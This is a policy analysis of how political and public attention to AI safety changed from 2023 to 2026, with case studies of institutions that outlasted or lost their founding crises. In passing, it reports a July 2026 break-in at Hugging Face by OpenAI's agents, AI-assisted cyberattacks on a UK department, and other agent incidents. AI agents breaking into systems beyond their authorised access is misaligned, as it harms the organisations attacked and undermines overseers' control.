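Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, publishes the most useful counts in its yearly AI Index. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers the legislatures of 75 countries and territories, and it found that the number of sessions whose records mentioned "artificial intelligence" rose by 21 percent between 2023 and 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does not update that figure, so the count ends just before the turn to growth. Some of the American counts continue for another year.

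| Stanford HAI's and earlier counts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative sessions mentioning AI, worldwide | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | – | 171 | 221 | – |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| US federal regulations on AI | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI laws passed by US states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |

Dashes mark years with no stated figure. The number of witnesses fell by 22 percent between 2023 and 2025 but was still more than five times the 2022 figure. The number of federal regulations levelled off, and state legislatures passed more laws every year. American politicians therefore mostly stayed interested in AI after 2023, at least until the end of 2025.

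The counts are a much weaker measure of attention to the dangers. They treat a session on AI in hospitals the same as one on loss of control, and a session with fifty mentions the same as a session with one. Many of the state laws deal with harms that are already common. Stanford HAI found that in 2024 alone, 12 more states passed laws against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in elections. Federal regulations include both export controls and orders meant to remove barriers to AI, so their number can stay steady even when policy reverses.

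Members of Congress still hear a lot about AI, but they now hear more of it from people who sell it. Companies supplied 13 percent of witnesses in the 2017–18 Congress and 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while academics' share fell from 26 to 15 percent.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post from January 2026, comes closer to measuring concern about the most capable systems. Anthropic's model Claude collected and scored public statements by every member of Congress about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. Roughly 20 took the prospect of AGI seriously, and the post names Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as two who were also concerned about safety. Rick Crawford, a Republican, took AGI seriously too but did not discuss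 the risk of extinction. Members of both parties were preoccupied with China.

A model did the scoring and nobody had done the same exercise in 2023, so the post cannot show whether interest had fallen. It does give a low baseline of twenty members, less than 4 percent of Congress, for the months before the incidents of 2026.

The records for Britain are thinner. University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* covers British MPs' speeches only from 2015 to 2022, and Stanford HAI gives a single total for the country, 710 sessions from 2016 to 2024. Individual debates give a rough idea of the change. According to Hansard, the Conservative MP Matt Warman opened a Commons debate in June 2023 by saying it was extraordinary that the House had never held a general debate on AI before. In December 2025, MPs debated AI safety specifically in Westminster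 Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 26 October 2026, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to ask the Commons for restrictions on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Mansfield's *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026). Three debates are too few to establish a trend, but their subjects moved from AI in general to its safety and then to limits on building it.

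A fuller count of British activity would need care because AI has distorted the record. The Spectator Australia's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that MPs and peers asked twice as many written questions in 2025 as in 2024, and that Commons clerks blamed AI for the rise. An increase in questions about AI could therefore reflect greater use of AI to write them rather than greater political interest in the subject.

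Similarly, news counts and search data can show when people became curious about AI, but not whether they were paying attention to its dangers, because an article about a new chatbot and one about an escaped agent both contain the words "artificial intelligence". Google Trends, the usual source for search data, also gives relative interest instead of the number of searches. Tracking attention to the dangers from 2023 to 2026 would require reading the articles and sorting them by the same rules each year.

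### Worried voters with other priorities

The public has become more worried about AI since 2023, but few people treat it as one of their main political issues. Pollsters call the importance people give an issue compared with others its "salience". People who are frightened of AI may still vote based on other issues, such as food prices.

Our World in Data points out that comparable polls over several years are rare. It found only a few recurring surveys, including two by YouGov that ask Americans about automation of their jobs and whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Ipsos reported in *The British reserve* (2026) that the share of Britons who thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 38 percent in 2026. Such products made 62 percent of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent across 32 countries. In the United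 States, Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20 percent a year before.

Many people also say they fear catastrophe when pollsters ask about it. In a December poll of 1,287 British adults, YouGov found that 75 percent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29 percent were very concerned. Both YouGov and Ipsos reported rising worry in September 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings from people in the industry, and Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026) previewed a wider survey of attitudes to technology.

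Many of these worries are about things the institutes of 2023 do not work on. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's official statistics agency, asked adults about AI's negative effects in June 2026, 81 percent mentioned difficulty in telling whether news is fake, 77 percent the use of personal data without consent, and 63 percent a greater chance of cybercrime (ONS, 2026). King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten respondents were worried about the economic effects. American concern about AI's impact on the environment grew over the year before September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). A politician could respond to most of these voters with retraining schemes or limits on data centres, without supporting a body that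 tests models for dangerous abilities.

AI ranks much lower when pollsters ask about the country's most important issues. Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) found that in November 2026, 37 percent of Britons named immigration and 37 percent named inflation, followed by the economy at 31 percent, defence and foreign affairs at 18 and the NHS at 17. AI was not in the top five, so at most about 17 percent can have named it. Ipsos' *Seven in ten (70%) Britons expect Labour to increase personal taxes* (2026) shows that the leading issues in October, after September's warnings, were immigration, the economy and inflation.

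The official survey's results have barely changed. In August 2025, ONS (2025) found the cost of living, the NHS and the economy at the top of the list, at 87, 82 and 70 percent. They still topped it in June 2026, at 88, 78 and 70 percent. These figures are much higher than Ipsos's, probably because the surveys ask the question differently, so the two should not be combined into one trend.

American voters have similar priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters ranked the economy, healthcare and the Iran war highest in October 2026. In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living.

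Some politicians hear something different. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said AI was consistently among the top issues, and perhaps the top one, for voters back home (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Foster leads the campaign for a special House committee on AI, so he may meet an unusual number of people who share his interest. He also spoke in September, five months after Punchbowl surveyed the staff.

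A party could still take up the subject. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. An ambitious politician might see a chance to win those voters over, though it is hard to gain many votes with an issue they rank below the economy.

These polls do not fit Downs's cycle very well. He described a public that becomes alarmed and then bored, but people in Britain and America kept growing more worried about AI while leaders talked less about safety. It was mainly governments that lost interest in 2025. The public probably had not gone through Downs's stage of alarmed discovery in 2023. Gill doubted at the time that voters would notice Sunak's success at Bletchley Park.

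### Did other crises crowd AI out?

One explanation for that decline is that leaders had more urgent problems. This has some merit, since a prime minister has limited time, and questions about the single most important issue make subjects compete directly. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that by early May 2026 the economy was again American voters' top concern, after several weeks in which the Iran war had ranked first. Asked to answer in their own words, 28 percent named the economy and a combined 24 percent named Iran, foreign policy or war. AI had little chance of ranking first in those weeks.

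But if crises had driven AI safety off leaders' agendas, its worst periods should coincide with the crises, and mostly they do not.

| Competing event | When | AI policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine | From February 2022 | Governments and companies founded all the bodies of 2023 while it continued |
| War in Gaza | From October 2023 | The Bletchley Park summit opened 25 days after Hamas attacked Israel |
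| British and American elections | July and November 2024 | Legislatures mentioned AI in more sessions than in 2023, and the Network first met 15 days after the American vote |
| Broad American tariffs | April 2025 | Both governments had already turned toward growth |
| Iran war | Spring 2026 | Trump signed his order on pre-release testing in June |

Sunak called the 2024 UK election on the second day of the Seoul summit, but ministers there still agreed the most precise text on severe risks of any summit in the series. Elections mattered a great deal, but by replacing politicians rather than by distracting them.

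The turn came in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and issued another on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and Starmer announced his AI Opportunities Action Plan. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) describes AI as central to the British government's plans for growth and public services. When Lord Vallance, a technology minister, presented the plan to the Lords in May 2025, he announced £42 million for three "frontier AI exemplars", according to Hansard. Ministers at Bletchley Park had used the word "frontier" for models that might cause catastrophe, and eighteen months later they were also using it for projects to improve public services.

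Washington was just as active on AI in 2025. Stanford HAI's timeline for the year includes a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate removed from a spending bill in July, and an AI Action Plan with three executive orders later that month. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and in December he signed an order to curb state AI laws. An administration distracted from AI by wars and tariffs would have done much less. The timing therefore fits the explanation that political aims changed better than the explanation that other issues displaced AI, and Kingdon's account fits 2025 best of the three accounts.

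Crises may still have had smaller effects. Starmer's promised AI law might have been given parliamentary time in a quieter period. Worries about the economy also made growth a more attractive priority, so the two explanations overlap. But when a war ends, a distracted leader might return to AI safety, while one who has changed his mind about AI will not return for that reason alone. Attention to safety did return in 2026, even though the Iran war was still among American voters' main concerns in October.

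### What raised attention in 2026

Some politicians were anxious before anything dramatic had happened. In April 2026 a House subcommittee met to discuss AI's potential. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Min, a subcommittee member, says the discussion ranged from staff putting sensitive government data into chatbots to fears of destruction. In June, Kashmir Reader reported that Sanders had complained that Congress had held no serious debate on the existential threat in the three years since the open letter calling for a pause.

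That month Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement and urged companies to consider slowing or pausing development. Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) said the warning echoed its own 2023 letter, which companies had not heeded. Unlike the 2023 request to stop, which came from outsiders, this warning came from one of the leading laboratories.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, is an awkward issue for politicians. It could shorten the time between models, so a law that takes two years to pass might arrive several model generations late. The work also happens inside companies, before there is a product to inspect. Ministers can see a cyberattack happen, but they depend largely on a company and its staff to learn how much research the company has handed to its models.

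The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave politicians a more concrete example of AI risk, and Anthropic and AISI reported incidents of their own. On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament about these incidents and announced £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

Narayan said that existing good practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the incidents. In the same statement, he said that the organisations affected had all met the cybersecurity standards of their jurisdictions. Both can be true only if those standards require less than good practice, which is an argument for raising them.

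The break-in is the closest thing to one of Birkland's focusing events since these bodies were created. It was sudden and harmful, and it suggested that greater harm was possible. But the victim was a technology company, most voters lost nothing, and officials and the public did not learn all the details at once. Congress and Parliament are also in recess for much of August. Political activity rose fastest in September, after the subject became associated with a particular person.

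On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, a personal estimate that nobody has a method to confirm. He thought the risk from current models was low but worried about what self-improvement might produce.

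The same day, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to the UN secretary-general, the head of the OECD and Burnham to ask for a multinational treaty on the "safe and regulated development of superintelligence", which he wanted the G7 and G20 to take up. Jones said he did not want to ban innovation, which put him closer to the government than many of his colleagues. The following week, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

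Congress reacted at the same time. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, began working on an AI safety bill. According to LaCasse, sources told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason. LaCasse thought there might be little chance of passing anything before the November elections. Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in and planned an investigation. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to Common Dreams, and arranged a closed briefing for members with Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. By the end of the month, Trump had signed his pact with the technology companies.

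This roughly fits Birkland's work, except for the delay. Campaigners had spent three years preparing proposals, and politicians took them up within days. Kingdon's policy window had also reopened in Britain, where the prime minister had been in office for less than two months and had not yet committed to his predecessor's position.

In the last week of November, hackers forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted them. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times. "Assisted" could mean anything from writing a convincing email to finding the weakness, and some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. Still, the attack differs politically from the July break-in because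 it directly affected a public service, and people who depend on benefits can understand a service that stops working.

At the same hearing Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office in July. He was citing the letter from AISI's directors on self-improvement, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before. His remark seems right about Westminster but does not yet describe the electorate, since AI was not among the top five issues in the Ipsos poll published ten days before the hearing. That poll came before the attack on the pensions department, so the next one may be different.

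### Do company warnings inflate the danger?

Sceptics suspect that AI companies gain from frightening people. A firm that says its next model might be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the model will be very powerful. This suspicion was harder to dismiss in September, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Marketing was to begin in mid-October at the earliest, and AJ Bell reported a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Jones acknowledged the suspicion in his letter, writing that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype".

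The same complaint has foreign and commercial versions. *AI Bill* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by warning against "fearmongering". The report appeared in Stanisland Magazine, a culture magazine and so a weak source on diplomacy. Rules can also suit the companies that ask for them. OpenAI lobbied Congress in September for mandatory national safety requirements, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small competitor can.

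Coxon replied, "This is not a marketing stunt". His resignation makes the claim easier to believe, because he accused his former employer of acting irresponsibly, which is unlikely to help its marketing. Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and was not clearly on course to have one, which few companies would choose to tell prospective shareholders. City AM reported that Amodei and more than 1,000 other AI workers had also recently backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier development. A real slowdown could cost their companies a lot of money.

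The incidents are even harder to explain as marketing. The break-in brought OpenAI a Senate inquiry, and AISI, which has no product to sell, published its own failure. AISI's tests also show AI's cyber abilities growing fast, and those results don't depend on anyone's opinion about whether AI could end the world.

But sincere people can be wrong, and a sincere warning can still serve a company's interests. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less careful rivals would otherwise get there first. A company that believes this can issue honest warnings and still use them to argue that it should be in the lead. Politicians therefore have reason to investigate the warnings, as Jones proposed when he wrote, "Either way, governments must now step in".

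Claims about AI's cyber abilities are the easiest to check. Claims about self-improvement are the hardest, and much of the evidence for them comes from the companies. Political interest that rests on insiders' predictions is also easy to lose. Coxon said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2030 passes without a disaster, many voters will remember the prediction but forget that it described only a possibility, even if the risk was real and governments had reduced it.

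## What happened to similar bodies once their founding crisis had passed?

Some bodies kept working for decades, some slowed down and some lost all their staff. Leaders' attention fell at some point in all five cases compared here, so a drop in attention does not by itself determine the outcome. The Financial Stability Board and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) carried on. Progress on nuclear security slowed after leaders stopped meeting about it. Two American advisory offices lost all their staff, even though Congress had created both by law.

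| Body | Founding event | Design | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | Fear of nuclear terrorism, without an attack | Leaders' meeting every two years, no secretariat | Hosts' budgets and voluntary pledges | Ended as planned; five standing bodies took on tasks, and progress later slowed |
| White House pandemic offices, since 2016 | Ebola, then Covid-19 | A presidential unit, then an office created by law | No dedicated budget for the second office | First unit disbanded in 2018; second office opened in 2023 and was empty from mid-2025 to July 2026 |
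| Financial Stability Board, since 2009 | Financial crisis of 2008 | Small secretariat without a treaty, serving central banks, finance ministries and regulators | Mostly from the Bank for International Settlements | Still working |
| IPCC, since 1988 | Scientists' warnings, without a single disaster | Panel of governments with unpaid authors | Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments | Working on its seventh assessment |
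| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Worry that Congress lacked technical advice of its own | Office created by law, with a board split equally between the parties | About $20 million a year from Congress | Congress stopped paying for it |

### Summits that ended on purpose

President Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to make it harder for terrorists to get material for a nuclear bomb. No terrorist had ever used one, so the leaders, like those at Bletchley Park, were responding to something that might happen. They met in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again. Countries could make promises alone or join a "gift basket", a set of commitments that several governments signed together. The 2016 summit produced 13 gift baskets, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit*, though many built on earlier promises.

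Leaders were still interested when they ended the nuclear security summits. Kile, in *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*, counted 52 countries and 35 heads of state or government at the last one. In the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), the leaders announced the end of the process "in this format" and attached voluntary action plans for five existing bodies: the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Interpol and two partnerships against the spread of dangerous materials.

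Some of the participants also set up a contact group of senior officials, who would meet once a year alongside the IAEA's main conference and check whether countries were keeping their promises. Its size is uncertain because Reif and Horner (2016), in *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*, reported 29 countries, while the joint statement on GovInfo, the US government's document site, lists 39 governments.

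Experts doubted at the time that this would be enough. Reif and Horner quote Trevor Findlay, a Harvard researcher, who called the IAEA's plan "more wish list than action plan" because it gave the agency no new authority or money. Miles Pomper, a nonproliferation specialist, expected the subject to go from a high-level political issue to a technical one until terrorists carried out an attack.

Pomper was largely right. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material. NTI (2020) found that progress had slowed significantly over the previous two years, after substantial improvement between 2012 and 2018. The improvement outlasted the final summit by about two years, probably because governments were still carrying out what they had promised. In its next index, NTI (2023) found that nuclear security was getting worse for the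 first time. Political instability and crime had raised the risks in 12 of the 22 countries with material usable in weapons, up from five in the previous index, according to NTI's *Restore forward progress on nuclear security* (2023).

NTI plausibly blames the slowdown partly on the end of the summits, but the pandemic and the collapse of relations with Russia came in the same years and would have done damage anyway. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, one of the five bodies with an action plan, is an example. It kept running exercises after the summits ended and held full meetings in 2017 and 2019, according to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*. The United States and Russia co-chaired it, and it paused all official meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. More summits might not have saved it, since Russia had already stayed away from the last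 one.

The IAEA did better. In March 2022 it held the first conference to review an amended treaty that obliges countries to protect their nuclear facilities, although few governments made new promises there, according to NTI's *Multilateral Drivers of Progress*. The 2023 index also showed some improvement, with stocks of highly enriched uranium falling and twice as many countries meeting their obligation to protect nuclear materials and facilities, according to a summary by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. In the Lowy Institute's *Ten years after nuclear security summits, what now?* (2026), Sitara Noor, a nuclear security specialist, concludes that the summits helped the work continue by shaping the mandates of bodies such as the IAEA, although leaders' interest had "waned considerably".

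The IAEA had staff, a treaty and scheduled meetings, so it could continue its work without presidents' involvement, but it could not get governments to act as quickly as presidents could. Its nuclear security work also still depends on voluntary funding, which Noor thinks shows that the work is not treated as a priority.

### A pandemic office with a law and no budget

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Obama's White House created a unit for global health security and left its successors a playbook for outbreaks. Trump's first administration was briefed on the playbook, which was then "thrown onto a shelf", according to Politico (quoted in SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*, 2026). Trump disbanded the unit in 2018, less than two years before Covid-19 arrived. Former officials who defended the decision said that other staff had taken over its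 duties.

In December 2022, Congress tried to stop a president from doing this again by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law. The statute (U.S. Code, *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*) makes the office's director the president's principal adviser on pandemics, allows up to 25 employees and requires a report to Congress every two years. AABB (2023), an association for blood banks and related therapies, reported that the office opened in the summer of 2023 and took over the work of the White House's Covid-19 and mpox teams.

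Congress never gave the White House pandemic preparedness office its own budget. Paul Friedrichs, the office's first director, estimated that doing everything the law required would cost about $6.8 million, according to Goodman's *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*. That is less than the American AI institute gets in a year. The office borrowed staff from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries. It still got a good deal done, including a new playbook and regular bird flu meetings among the responsible agencies, held daily at the start of the outbreak in cattle.

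The office's borrowed staff were easy to lose. A former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that it had grown to more than 20 experts under President Biden, that Trump's second administration inherited six, and that all six had left by the end of June 2025. Only Congress can abolish the office, as the legal scholar Lawrence Gostin told Goodman, but a president can leave it empty. A report to Congress was due on 29 June 2026 under the statute's timetable, but the office had nobody to write it.

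A few days later the White House appointed Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, to lead the office. By then the country had been through a record measles outbreak and a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, and Ebola was spreading in Congo. A former official complained that nobody could run such an office as "an army of one" (NOTUS, *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*). In September the Atlantic Council was still asking Trump to restore the White House's capacity (*How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, 2026).

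The White House told NOTUS that three of its councils were handling pandemic preparedness together with the agencies. Some of the work did continue, because health agencies fight outbreaks under any president, but coordination suffered more. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. More than a year later officials had not finished the rules, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

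### Two bodies that kept going

The Financial Stability Board was created in response to an actual disaster. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the following April the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the board to find weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate new rules. They built it from a smaller forum that the G7 had set up in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. That forum had not prevented the crash, but its members and meetings were already in place when leaders wanted something stronger.

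G20 leaders met twice a year in 2009 and 2010 and then once a year, and their agenda spread to many other subjects. The Financial Stability Board continued its work. Since 2011 it has published an annual list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national regulators require those banks to hold more capital. The board has no treaty and cannot force countries to act, but it does not have to ask a legislature for money each year because the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, houses it in Basel and pays most of its costs.

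The board's members probably matter more than its host. Central bankers and regulators have to watch banks every day, whether or not their presidents care, and national laws already let them inspect a bank's books. The board gives them a place to coordinate how they use these powers. Even so, authorities may not follow agreed plans in a crisis. When Credit Suisse, one of the listed banks, failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead of using the plan they had prepared for winding it up.

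The IPCC has lasted longer. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, when scientists' warnings and a severe American drought had made global warming a political subject. It published its first assessment in 1990 and has completed five more since, while political interest in climate change has risen and fallen several times. The panel also survived having to admit in 2010 that its latest assessment had greatly exaggerated how fast Himalayan glaciers might disappear.

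The panel also survived a loss of money when the first Trump administration stopped American contributions in 2017, and other governments gave more. It needs relatively little because its authors work without pay and their employers cover much of the cost. Each assessment also ends with governments electing new leaders and planning the next one, so the panel continues unless governments decide to stop it.

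A scientific assessment can continue to work well while the people it advises ignore it, so neither body's survival proves that it solved its problem. Governments have had IPCC reports for 36 years, and fossil fuel emissions are far higher than when the panel began.

### An office that Congress stopped paying for

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies for its members, though no crisis had prompted it to do so. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, members were arguing about supersonic aircraft, pollution and missile defence, and they disliked depending on the president's experts. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on the office's board. Over its lifetime, the office produced about 750 reports and other publications.

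Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and wanted to begin with Congress itself. They ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. This saved roughly one percent of what Congress spent on its own operations. Critics said the office duplicated other agencies' work and was too slow, because a major study could take more than a year and arrive after the vote. Some conservatives also remembered its sceptical work on President Reagan's missile defence programme.

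The balanced board had protected the office's reputation but did not win it enough defenders in a budget fight. The office mainly served committees, so many ordinary members would not have missed it. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists in law, but later attempts to restore its funding failed. In 2019, 24 years after the closure, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, set up a larger science and technology team that does some of the same work.

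### How often international bodies die

Five cases chosen because they are well known cannot show what usually happens. For that, researchers have counted much larger groups of organisations.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, studied 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Of these, 218 (39 percent) had died by 2015. The study included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, it merged with another, a successor replaced it, or it showed no activity for more than ten years.

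That definition of death is broad enough to include the League of Nations, although the United Nations took over many of its functions. Successors replaced 61 of the dead organisations, and another 40 merged with others or were absorbed. The remaining 117, about 21 percent of all the organisations studied, ended with no formal successor.

Her figures also suggest that about 8 percent of organisations die within ten years of their founding, as 47 of the 561 in the study did. All 561 had about ten years in which to die, because the youngest dated from 2005 and she checked their fate in 2015. The estimate is probably a little too low, because an organisation that became inactive in 2008 would not yet have reached ten years of inactivity.

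Organisations with many members were less likely to end, though this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. Organisations with technical or scientific tasks were also less likely to end. More organisations ended around the world wars and again in the 1990s, when 18 percent of existing organisations ended, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. In a later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni again found that outside shocks were a leading cause. The largest organisations are safer. In *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022), Dijkstra and Debre found that only 21 major organisations had ended since 1815.

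An organisation can survive, however, with an office and some meetings but little progress toward its purpose. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls such an organisation a "zombie". She classified 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members, year by year. An organisation was alive if it met at least once in the year and its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from factors such as their wealth and the distance between them. It was a zombie if it was active but trade fell short of that prediction. It was dead if the main yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent zombies and 10 percent dead.

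Trade is a crude measure of what an organisation achieves, because it also depends on wars, recessions and tariffs set elsewhere. One of Gray's examples is a West African economic community that did little for trade but became an important peacekeeper in the 1990s, which a strict test of its founding purpose would miss. She also found that organisations were more often alive when their staff had real independence and their headquarters were in a city where skilled people were willing to live.

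Dormant organisations can recover, as the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, did in 2012 after 18 years without a full meeting. Gray later argued in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026) that a dormant organisation can cheaply preserve legal authority, institutional memory and contacts until governments want them again. Her example is the body that European governments used from 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. It lost its purpose when the aid ended, but members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, whose staff now run the G7's questionnaire for AI companies. The American pandemic office fits her argument less well, because it kept its legal authority but lost the people who knew how to use it.

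### Ten bodies as a worked example

If ten AI bodies fared like the trade organisations Gray studied, about five would be alive, four would be zombies and one would be dead.

Chance alone makes that a loose forecast. Even if the shares were exactly right and each body's fate were independent of the others, there would be only about a two-in-three chance that four to six were alive, and about a one-in-three chance of no deaths. The bodies of 2023 are also not independent, since the British government has supported several of them and one prime minister could weaken those together.

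Gray's percentages also describe organisations of all ages, whereas the AI bodies are about three years old. The 8 percent from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data fits their age better. It implies that about one of ten such bodies would be dead by 2033, but we can't infer from it how many of the others would be zombies.

The larger problem is that the AI bodies of 2023 differ from the organisations in these studies. Both researchers counted organisations that several governments had founded, with a permanent office and a budget. The British and American institutes are each part of a single government, the AI summits have no secretariat, the Hiroshima process began as a leaders' communiqué, and the Frontier Model Forum belongs to companies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also left out occasional conferences and bodies created by other international organisations, which would exclude the UN's new scientific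 panel. China's WAICO comes closest to qualifying, because governments founded it by a formal agreement, but they did so only in 2026.

The base rate probably overstates most of these bodies' chances of survival. Governments have to negotiate with each other to end a treaty organisation, while a minister can close an office with an announcement. But a small office costs little and may survive because nobody bothers to close it.

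The labels "alive", "dead" and "zombie" are also harder to apply to the AI institutions. The UN's advisory body on AI has ended, but "dead" undersells it, because it finished its report and led to two larger bodies. The New Delhi summit looked like the work of a zombie institution if judged by what ministers wanted at Bletchley Park, but of one that was clearly alive if judged by what India wanted.

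### Where the comparison with AI fails

Gray's case for dormancy is weaker for AI institutes, because AI changes much faster than anything the older bodies dealt with. A fence around a uranium store does much the same job after ten years, and the IPCC can spend five to seven years on an assessment without its physics going out of date. But a 2023 test of cyber abilities is of little use for a model released in 2026. An AI institute that lay dormant for five years would keep its name and perhaps its legal authority, but its tests would be obsolete and most of its staff would have to learn the field again.

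Private companies also hold much of the knowledge that the AI institutes need, and the institutes can test unreleased models only if companies let them. By contrast, governments own or license most of the material that the nuclear summits tried to protect, the IPCC's authors mostly assess published research, and bank regulators can demand a bank's records. The Financial Stability Board is therefore a less encouraging precedent than it seems. It coordinates regulators who already had power over the industry, whereas most members of the AI institutes' network have no such power.

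The third difference may help the AI bodies. Noor points out that nuclear security succeeds when nothing happens, which makes it hard to keep politicians interested. AI systems have kept producing incidents, and British and American leaders were paying more attention to their dangers in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier. In that sense the founding crisis has not passed, and leaders may stay interested for longer than the nuclear summits suggest. But the pandemic office shows that repeated alarms may achieve little, since the White House sent it only one official after measles, hantavirus and Ebola.

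## What would keep these bodies working when attention moves on?

No single safeguard can keep these bodies working, because a public body can stop working for several reasons. A minister may abolish it, a finance ministry may underfund it, its experts may leave, or governments may stop reading what it writes. Seven features each protect against some of these dangers. AISI has five, more than any other body compared here, but it lacks the two that only Parliament can provide.

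### How each feature protects a body

Abolishing a statutory body is slow and public because the government has to bring a bill, find time for it and defend it in debate. A minister who would willingly close a body by letter during the summer recess may decide that the argument isn't worth having. But a statute doesn't guarantee that a body will be staffed. The White House's pandemic office had no staff even though the law that created it was still in force.

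A body with funding fixed for several years keeps its money unless somebody decides to cut it, while one on a yearly budget can shrink because the legislature was busy with something else. AISI's settlement runs to 2029/30, so it can offer researchers jobs that last beyond the next Budget and sign longer contracts for computing power. A later chancellor can still reopen the settlement.

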